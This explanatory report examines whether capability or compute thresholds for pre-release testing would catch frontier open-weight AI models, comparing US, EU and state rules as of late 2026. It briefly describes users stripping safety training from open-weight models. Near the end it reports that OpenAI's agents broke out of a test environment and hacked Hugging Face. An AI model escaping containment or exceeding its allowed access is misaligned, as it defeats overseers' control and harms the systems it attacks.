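# Would a numeric capability threshold for pre-release testing catch frontier open-weight AI models?

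## Open-weight releases, pre-release testing and what a threshold does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users of closed models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, send requests to a service run by the developer or a licensed partner and never hold the model. Governments and AI companies are debating rules that would require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release if it scores above a set level. Open-weight models are the hard case for such rules because a developer cannot withdraw one after release. Whether a numeric threshold would catch the most capable open-weight models depends on what it measures and on what "most capable" means.

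### Weights, and why publication is final

Training an AI model consists largely of adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the part of a model that captures what it has learned, which is why arguments about openness in AI are mostly about weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

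Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model privately, so a bank need not send its records to an outside company. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on examples of their own, perhaps for legal drafting or for a language that the original developer neglected. Outside researchers can examine the model directly and look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous these benefits may well outweigh the added risk. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source. Most developers keep their training data and training code to themselves, so a user can change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.)

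The same access lets a user remove the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this once the weights are on someone else's machine. A user can undo the training that taught the model to refuse, delete the code that blocks harmful outputs, or fine-tune the model for the harmful task itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little skill or money. They point to thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Fine-tuning that looks harmless also sometimes weakens a model's safety training by accident, without anyone noticing.

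Hugging Face or a similar host can delete a model's files, which stops some casual misusers but doesn't affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model can fix a flaw only by publishing a better version and hoping that people switch, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The case for testing before release is that a test that finds a dangerous capability after publication comes too late to stop people from obtaining the model.

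OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of such testing. The company delayed this open-weight model in July 2025 for extra safety work, and fine-tuned a copy to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Özcan and colleagues accept that this was sensible but object that OpenAI judged its own model by a standard it had set itself. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

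The "release" of an open-weight model can mean the date the developer first offers it through its own service or the date it publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its service on 17 July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported at the time that Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, and it met that date. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. A pre-release test of an open-weight model therefore has to finish before the weights are published, whether or not the model is already available through the service.

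### Who publishes open weights

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. The main developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes GLM. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) describes openness as a core strategy for all four. MiniMax and the delivery company Meituan also build very large models. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face data, reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the site's downloads in the year to July 2026, more than any other country's.

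Elsewhere, the list of open-weight developers is shorter and changes faster. Mistral, in France, publishes weights. Meta was for years the major exception among American developers, most of which kept their models closed, but in April 2026 it turned to a closed model, Muse Spark. By December, Amazon (2026) was comparing its new open-weight model, Ergo, with open-weight rivals that included Muse Spark Open. A rule that named companies would have needed rewriting twice that year, which is one advantage of specifying a level of capability instead.

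### Score, cut-off, duty

A capability threshold combines a score, a cut-off and a duty. The score is a number that summarises how well a model does on a defined set of tasks. The rule applies to models that score at or above the cut-off, and the duty is what their developers must then do, which here is to have the models tested before publishing them. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a version of each: a classified benchmark of cyber skills, a level that the director of the National Security Agency determines, and an invitation to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

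A capability threshold can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. A model may be able to do something dangerous that the score does not measure, which better benchmarks could address. Its score may be accurate but fall just under a badly placed cut-off, which a lower number could fix. Or it may score well above the cut-off while its developer ignores the duty to test, which a stronger law could help prevent.

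Many proposals base the threshold on training compute instead of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to design a test. But the danger depends on what a model can do, and compute is becoming a less reliable guide to that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A compute threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of those models.

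Kaplan's post also gives an example of a training measure that ranks models in the wrong order. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 was the stronger model, scoring 149 against 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The later stages of training made the difference, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A capability threshold avoids that error, but applying one means testing a model to learn whether the rule requires testing it. Compute may still be useful as an easy first screen for deciding which models to score.

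### Coverage and false positives

Coverage and false positives describe how well a cut-off sorts models. Frontier open releases are open-weight models that are among the most capable of their time, and coverage is the share of them that score at or above the cut-off. A false positive is a model that reaches the cut-off although the rule was not meant to catch it.

Suppose developers publish forty open-weight models in a year, and five of them are frontier releases. A cut-off of 150 on some index catches four of the five, for coverage of 80 percent, and two other models, which are false positives. Lowering the cut-off to 140 catches all five and raises coverage to 100 percent, but it also catches nine models that nobody was worried about. Their developers must pay for tests and wait for the results.

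The arithmetic is easy only because the example specifies which five models count as frontier. In practice people disagree about this, often without noticing, because they use "frontier" in several senses.

### Three meanings of "frontier open release"

The simplest meaning of "frontier open-weight model" is the best open-weight model at the time. On 3 December 2026 that was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to a comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) that used an index of progress from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. This definition requires no judgement about danger and no reference to closed models. Its weakness is that it always includes the best open model, even if that model is harmless, and excludes the runner-up, even if it is nearly as good.

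A frontier open release can also be defined as an open-weight model within a stated distance, in points or time, of the best model of any kind. Raschka uses time, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A 180-day limit would include both models, and a 120-day limit would include only Kimi. Under a 90-day limit, Kimi would have qualified when its weights came out on 4 November, at 64 days behind, but not on 3 December. This kind of definition therefore needs to specify when to measure the lag, for which the day of publication is the natural choice, and whether unreleased models count. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make all these lags longer.

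The remaining meaning depends on whether an open-weight model has a specified dangerous capability, regardless of rank or distance. AI companies already use this approach in their own safety frameworks. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build and use biological or chemical weapons. This meaning is the closest of the three to the reason for having a rule, but it takes the most work to apply because each danger needs its own test. It also doesn't settle what to do about a tenth model with a capability that nine published models already have. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as the problem of marginal risk, in which each release may add little to the existing danger but many small additions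 amount to a large one.

General ability and dangerous ability tend to rise together, so the three meanings will often agree, but they can differ. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in a British test of cyber skills. Moonshot deliberately widened the gap between general and cyber ability in the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cybersecurity material from its training data. According to the company's own figures in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solves 81 percent of the problems on a hard security benchmark, against 90.5 percent for a version without the restrictions.

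Whether a model counts as a frontier open release depends on which definition is used. Suppose an open-weight model called Heron scores 148 on a general index, where the best open-weight model scores 152 and the best closed model scores 160. Closed models first reached 148 five months ago, and careful testing finds that Heron gives no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Heron does not qualify under the first definition, because it is not the best open model. It does qualify if the definition covers models within six months of closed ones, but not if the definition requires dangerous capability.

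With a cut-off of 150, Heron is not tested. That is a miss if "frontier" is defined by distance, and it lowers coverage, but it is the right result under either of the other definitions. With a cut-off of 145, the same score means Heron is tested, which is correct under the distance definition and a false positive under the other two. If someone then downloads Heron and fine-tunes it on virology papers until it gives real help with dangerous experiments, its general score may not change at all, but the modified model now counts as frontier under the third definition.

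### Covered or tested

"Capture" can also mean either that a rule's definition covers a model or that someone actually tests the model before its weights are public. Coverage measures only the first. In the example of the five frontier releases, a cut-off of 150 covered four. If the developers of two of those four decline to take part, or operate where the law has no force, the rule still has 80 percent coverage, but only 40 percent of the frontier releases are tested.

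OpenAI tested gpt-oss although no threshold required it. A model can also go untested, however high its score, if the rule excludes its whole category, and changing the threshold would not fix that. According to CNN's *Open vs. closed*, people familiar with the American review framework of August 2026 said that it excludes open models for now.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company limited access to a group of large technology firms because it feared the model could power cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, Mythos had already found thousands of software flaws previously unknown to defenders,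 and more than 40 organisations besides the launch partners received access. A developer can restrict a model in this way only while it keeps the weights. If open-weight models trail closed ones by months, another developer will soon have a model of similar strength and will have to decide whether to publish its weights.

The White House order followed on 2 June, and Kimi K3 came out in July. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released. Its debut started a public dispute over whether the US government should restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei rejected a ban and called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

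## What current and proposed rules would cover

Amodei's call for mandatory testing of both open and closed models goes well beyond American law as it stood in December 2026. Federal testing of new models is voluntary. California and the European Union have binding rules, but both start from training compute. A few texts use dangerous capability as the trigger, but none gives a number that an outsider could check a model against. Most of the other bills and proposals combine compute with a minimum company size, so a developer with too little revenue is exempt from some or all of the duties, regardless of what its model can do.

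### The NSA's secret threshold

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June, is the closest thing in American policy to a capability threshold. Its benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone build a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

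Developers can't opt out of the designation, even though handing over a model is voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models or limit benchmarking to models that developers submit. The NSA could therefore designate an open-weight model after downloading its published weights.

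The order's timetable suits closed models better than open-weight ones. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who receive it before the public. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had a similar middle stage. A developer that publishes its weights directly on Hugging Face has no such stage, and it is unclear from the order how the 30 days would run in that case. Officials also cannot use this part of the order to require a licence for publishing models, because its last clause rules out that reading.

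### Closed models only, for now

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary programme. They previewed the result to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders know its terms only from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

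The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption applies to both Chinese and American models. That may have changed little in practice, because the scheme is voluntary. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible structure by arguing that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. His argument would count against any fixed numeric threshold, including one for closed models.

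The exemption was provisional from the start. At the 4 August meeting, officials told the industry that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Eight days later, WIRED reported that the change was almost certain. The fullest account of that story is a Chinese-language article from 凤凰网科技, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). A White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they reached the same "frontier" capability as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described the same plan as an extension of voluntary cybersecurity testing.

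Naming two models is more specific than "state-of-the-art", but it doesn't set a cut-off until someone chooses the test on which to compare them. That choice could decide whether Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is covered. By Raschka's count, the first publicly available closed model to match its general score appeared around 1 September, almost three weeks after WIRED's report. If GPT-5.6 was already on general sale by then, K3.1 Pro outscores it. A general test would probably cover K3.1 Pro, but a cyber test might not, because Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's cyber skills.

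Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have made the change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model, but an open-weight developer could go through the same process without the public knowing.

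### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The monitoring includes biological and chemical risks, so it is broader than the June order's cyber benchmark. The accord applies to a model if its developer has signed, regardless of any capability score or cut-off. It creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

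The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work, which is different from testing each model before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves. On 3 December they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

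Several of the accord's signatories publish open weights, and its reported terms do not exempt those models. But none of the Chinese developers signed, and neither did Amazon, so the accord does not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo.

### Capability tests in words

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S.5061) would give the NSA access, 21 days before release, to a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on dangerous tasks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in nearly the same words. The definition covered such models even if they had safeguards against misuse.

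For open-weight models, the key phrase in Warner's wording is "could be modified". Heron, the hypothetical model that became dangerous only after fine-tuning, would pass a test of its published version, but Warner's wording could catch it beforehand. The phrase is broad because almost any strong model could be made dangerous with enough data and computing power, and it limits neither. The wording also doesn't define "high" performance. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the wording alone whether its model was covered, and an official who wanted to cover the model could usually find an argument for doing so.

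The EU's AI Act has a similar test in words but supports it with a compute figure. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. For this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the European market. The law presumes a wide reach at 10,000 registered business users. (People who download weights from a public site don't register with the developer, so that count could badly understate the use of an open model.)

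A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is an exception. Otherwise it must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer runs these tests itself and doesn't have to give the Commission a period of access before release. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

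The Act has a narrow open-source exemption. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence can skip some technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a large open-weight model therefore has the same testing duties as the developer of a closed one. The Act applies to foreign developers that place models on the European market, and its recitals list direct download as one way of doing so. The developer's revenue does not affect whether the model is covered.

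### Compute plus the size of the company

The most detailed American bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan had argued that oversight should be in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The bill would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge. It defines a frontier model by training compute alone, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

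The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developers of such models, each adding to the duties of the one below. Every developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model and must report serious incidents. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough.

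Capability matters only within that framework. The company itself identifies the risk thresholds and assesses its models against them, with some help from a third party. No outsider has to test a given model before release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's deployment by emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contain no exemption for open weights. "Deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying, as an open release does. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. A developer that first offers a model through its own service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, might therefore have to file a second report when it publishes the weights, if the model is above the compute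 threshold.

The drafting has two weak points. First, the transparency report must list the risk assessments that a developer carried out under its framework, but only developers in the upper tiers need a framework, so a smaller developer could have nothing to list. Second, the under secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but cannot lower them. Yet the under secretary must take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build the same model with less compute.

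On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill under which stricter state laws would survive, but no full text was available by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

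The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two representatives released in June. That draft would require developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to publish risk frameworks and undergo outside audits every six months, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). On open weights, the contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open source. The draft would also establish the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in law and give it a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

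The move from $500 million in revenue to $50 million plus a spending test matters a good deal for open-weight developers. They give their models away, so they may earn little relative to what they can build. Spending is harder than revenue to keep low while training a leading model, though it falls as training gets cheaper.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, smaller developers of such models must still publish a basic transparency report when they deploy them. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law exempts open-weight models or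 requires anyone outside the company to test a model before release.

Representative Ted Lieu wants another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), passed before January. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year. This revenue floor fits new models awkwardly because, read literally, it leaves them out until they have had a full year to make money. The bill would require operators to keep the ability to shut the system down, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

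Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It would apply only to developers with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The company suggested a capability threshold for a later stage.

By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the Commerce Department's testing centre more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. More money would help it test models but would not determine which ones it should test.

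### What the floors let through

Suppose a laboratory is about to publish the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is as good at hacking as Mythos. Last year the laboratory earned $300 million, all from AI, and spent $700 million on AI research. Its totals over three years are $400 million earned and $1.5 billion spent. A cyber benchmark with its cut-off at Mythos's level would catch this model.

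Anthropic's proposal would exempt the laboratory, which is below both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The Great American AI Act draft would not require the six-monthly audits. California would require a basic report but no safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would put the laboratory in the middle tier, which requires a framework and a yearly audit but no licensed verifier. If the laboratory had spent $900 million over three years, it would drop to the bottom tier and have to provide little more than a transparency report and notice of serious incidents. The EU's testing duties would apply in full if the laboratory offered the model in Europe.

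The laboratory could also use less compute. At 9 × 10^25 operations, the same model would fall outside the FRONTIER Act and both state laws. Anthropic's training figures for 2026 show that this is realistic. The model would still exceed the EU's and Anthropic's compute thresholds, both 10^25, but Anthropic's floors would exempt it.

The FRONTIER Act counts gross revenue from any source, including affiliates. Meituan therefore exceeds the $5 billion figure through its food delivery business, and only its AI spending determines its tier. A start-up with a more capable model but no other business could have lighter duties. The floors spare small companies the cost of audits, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do.

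### Two open-weight releases under each text

The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo because both were recent in December 2026 and their developers differ greatly in size. "Cannot be known" means that the cut-off is secret or undefined. Where a rule uses a compute threshold, whether it covers a model depends on how many operations the developer used. Amazon is far above the company-wide revenue floors, but whether Moonshot is above them depends on the revenue in its accounts. The table has no unconditional "yes" for either model.

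| Text and status | Trigger and cut-off | Duty | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Ergo (Amazon, US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, in force | Classified cyber benchmark; secret level | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| August framework, in use but unpublished | Closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No, because it is open | No, because it is open |
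| Reported extension to open models, planned | Same capability as Mythos and GPT-5.6; no stated test | Voluntary pre-release testing | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| White House accord, signed | Developer's signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No, Moonshot did not sign | No, Amazon did not sign |
| Secure AI Act, Senate bill | "High" performance on dangerous tasks, now or after modification | NSA access 21 days before release | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
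| EU AI Act, in force | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer's own evaluations and risk reduction | Yes if over 10^25; otherwise cannot be known | Yes if over 10^25; otherwise cannot be known |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, House bill | Over 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending tiers | Reports, then framework and audit, then licensed verifier | Yes if over 10^26; tier depends on revenue and spending | Yes if over 10^26, probably in the top tier |
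| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | Published framework, audits every six months | Only if Moonshot clears the revenue floor | Revenue floor met; depends on the "frontier" definition |
| SB 53, in force, and RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Transparency report; safety framework for large developers | Main duties only if over both figures | Main duties if over 10^26 |
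| Anthropic's framework, company proposal | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Mandatory testing | Only if over 10^25 and one of the money figures | Probably, if over 10^25 |

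## Training compute as the first screen

Nobody can run a full battery of dangerous-capability tests on every model that appears on Hugging Face, so a simpler measure is needed to select which models to score. The usual candidate is training compute, which most of the existing laws and bills already use as a trigger. Being selected by a first screen has smaller consequences than meeting one of those legal triggers, because a selected model only has to be scored. But the screen can miss a strong model, just as the triggers can.

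### Estimating compute from a published model

The standard estimate for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model learns to predict. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The count uses active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token.

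Moonshot disclosed both inputs for Kimi K2, which it published in July 2025. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates only 32.6 billion of them per token, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 32.6 billion and 15.5 trillion gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a third of the EU's 10^25 line and about 3 percent of the 10^26 line in the American texts. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 9.7 × 10^25, which is 32 times too high and well above the EU's line.

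On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open-source models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between models' answers. By that ranking, it was the best open-weight model of its time, and so a frontier open release in the simplest sense, but a first screen at 10^25 would probably have left it unscored.

The estimate leaves out everything after pretraining, so we can say only that K2 is probably below 10^25. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), as does the FRONTIER Act. Those later stages would have had to use more than twice as much compute as pretraining to put K2 over 10^25.

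Some newer models also appear to fall below the EU's line of 10^25 operations. A later revision of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, with 32 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to 2.9 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot started from K2's weights and a regulator counted both runs, the total would still be only 5.9 × 10^24. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from South Korea's sovereign AI programme with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developer would have to train it on more than 50 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

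It is harder to tell which thresholds Kimi K3 crosses, because its total of 2.8 trillion parameters does not determine its training compute. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as K2, about 3 percent, it uses about 88 billion per token. Its training would then cross 10^25 FLOP after 19 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 190 trillion. On that assumption, K3 would probably cross the EU's threshold but not the American ones.

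### Why strong models can need little compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on a common capability scale and compared their scores with their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

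At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The compute needed would fall below 10^25 after about 15 months, and after two years it would be less than was used to train Kimi K2. The sixfold figure is an average and depends on benchmarks, which developers can train for without improving their models overall. Even if the true rate were only threefold, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take just over two years.

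Moonshot's report shows where some of these savings come from. In small-scale experiments, the company varied how many experts a model had for each one it used. Raising that ratio from 8 to 48 cut the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction error by a factor of 1.69. In another experiment, Moonshot trained an early version of K2 on the same text ten times, and the model answered 23.8 percent of the questions on a factual test correctly. When it trained instead on ten rewordings of the text, once each, the score rose to 28.9 percent. The training itself took about the same compute in both cases. (Another model had to write the rewordings, but the standard estimate ignores that cost.)

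Anthropic's recent progress also owes less to compute than one might expect. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

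Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Its gain in capability over GPT-4.5 was still about as large as the frontier's average gain in a year. A law that counts reinforcement learning would include the compute used in this stage, but an outsider who multiplies parameters by tokens would miss it.

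Users can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with enough computing at run time. Those figures are illustrative, and a hundredfold reduction is unlikely on every task. The problem is worse for open-weight models because the developer can't limit how much computing a downloader uses.

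Finally, a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model benefits from the stronger model's training compute, but the standard estimate for the new model includes none of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow so closely. Distillation explains only part of that difference. Chinese developers also adopt methods that American companies have proved, buy similar training tasks and read published research, and the article lists espionage as well. Most of these channels reduce the compute that a follower needs, whichever country it is in.

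### How far off the 10^26 line is

Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check the 10^26 threshold against actual models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the totals include reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. backslashN took this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute.

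Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that even with the latest efficiency gains, a developer would need about 10^26 operations to match the first version of Fable 5. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in models trained with that much compute, a 10^26 threshold remains useful for now. But such guesses are uncertain. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the disclosure he thought that several of them were probably below 10^26.

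IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold for leaving one serious incident outside regulation. Pho's (2026) *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that California decided the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish defended the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold that Anthropic has proposed since June. He expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs.

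### Why keep compute at all

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it can tell a regulator months ahead that a run will exceed a threshold. No benchmark score is available that early. The notice is especially useful for open-weight models, because evaluators have to finish testing before the weights are published. After publication, anyone can check the parameter count against the files, but they still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

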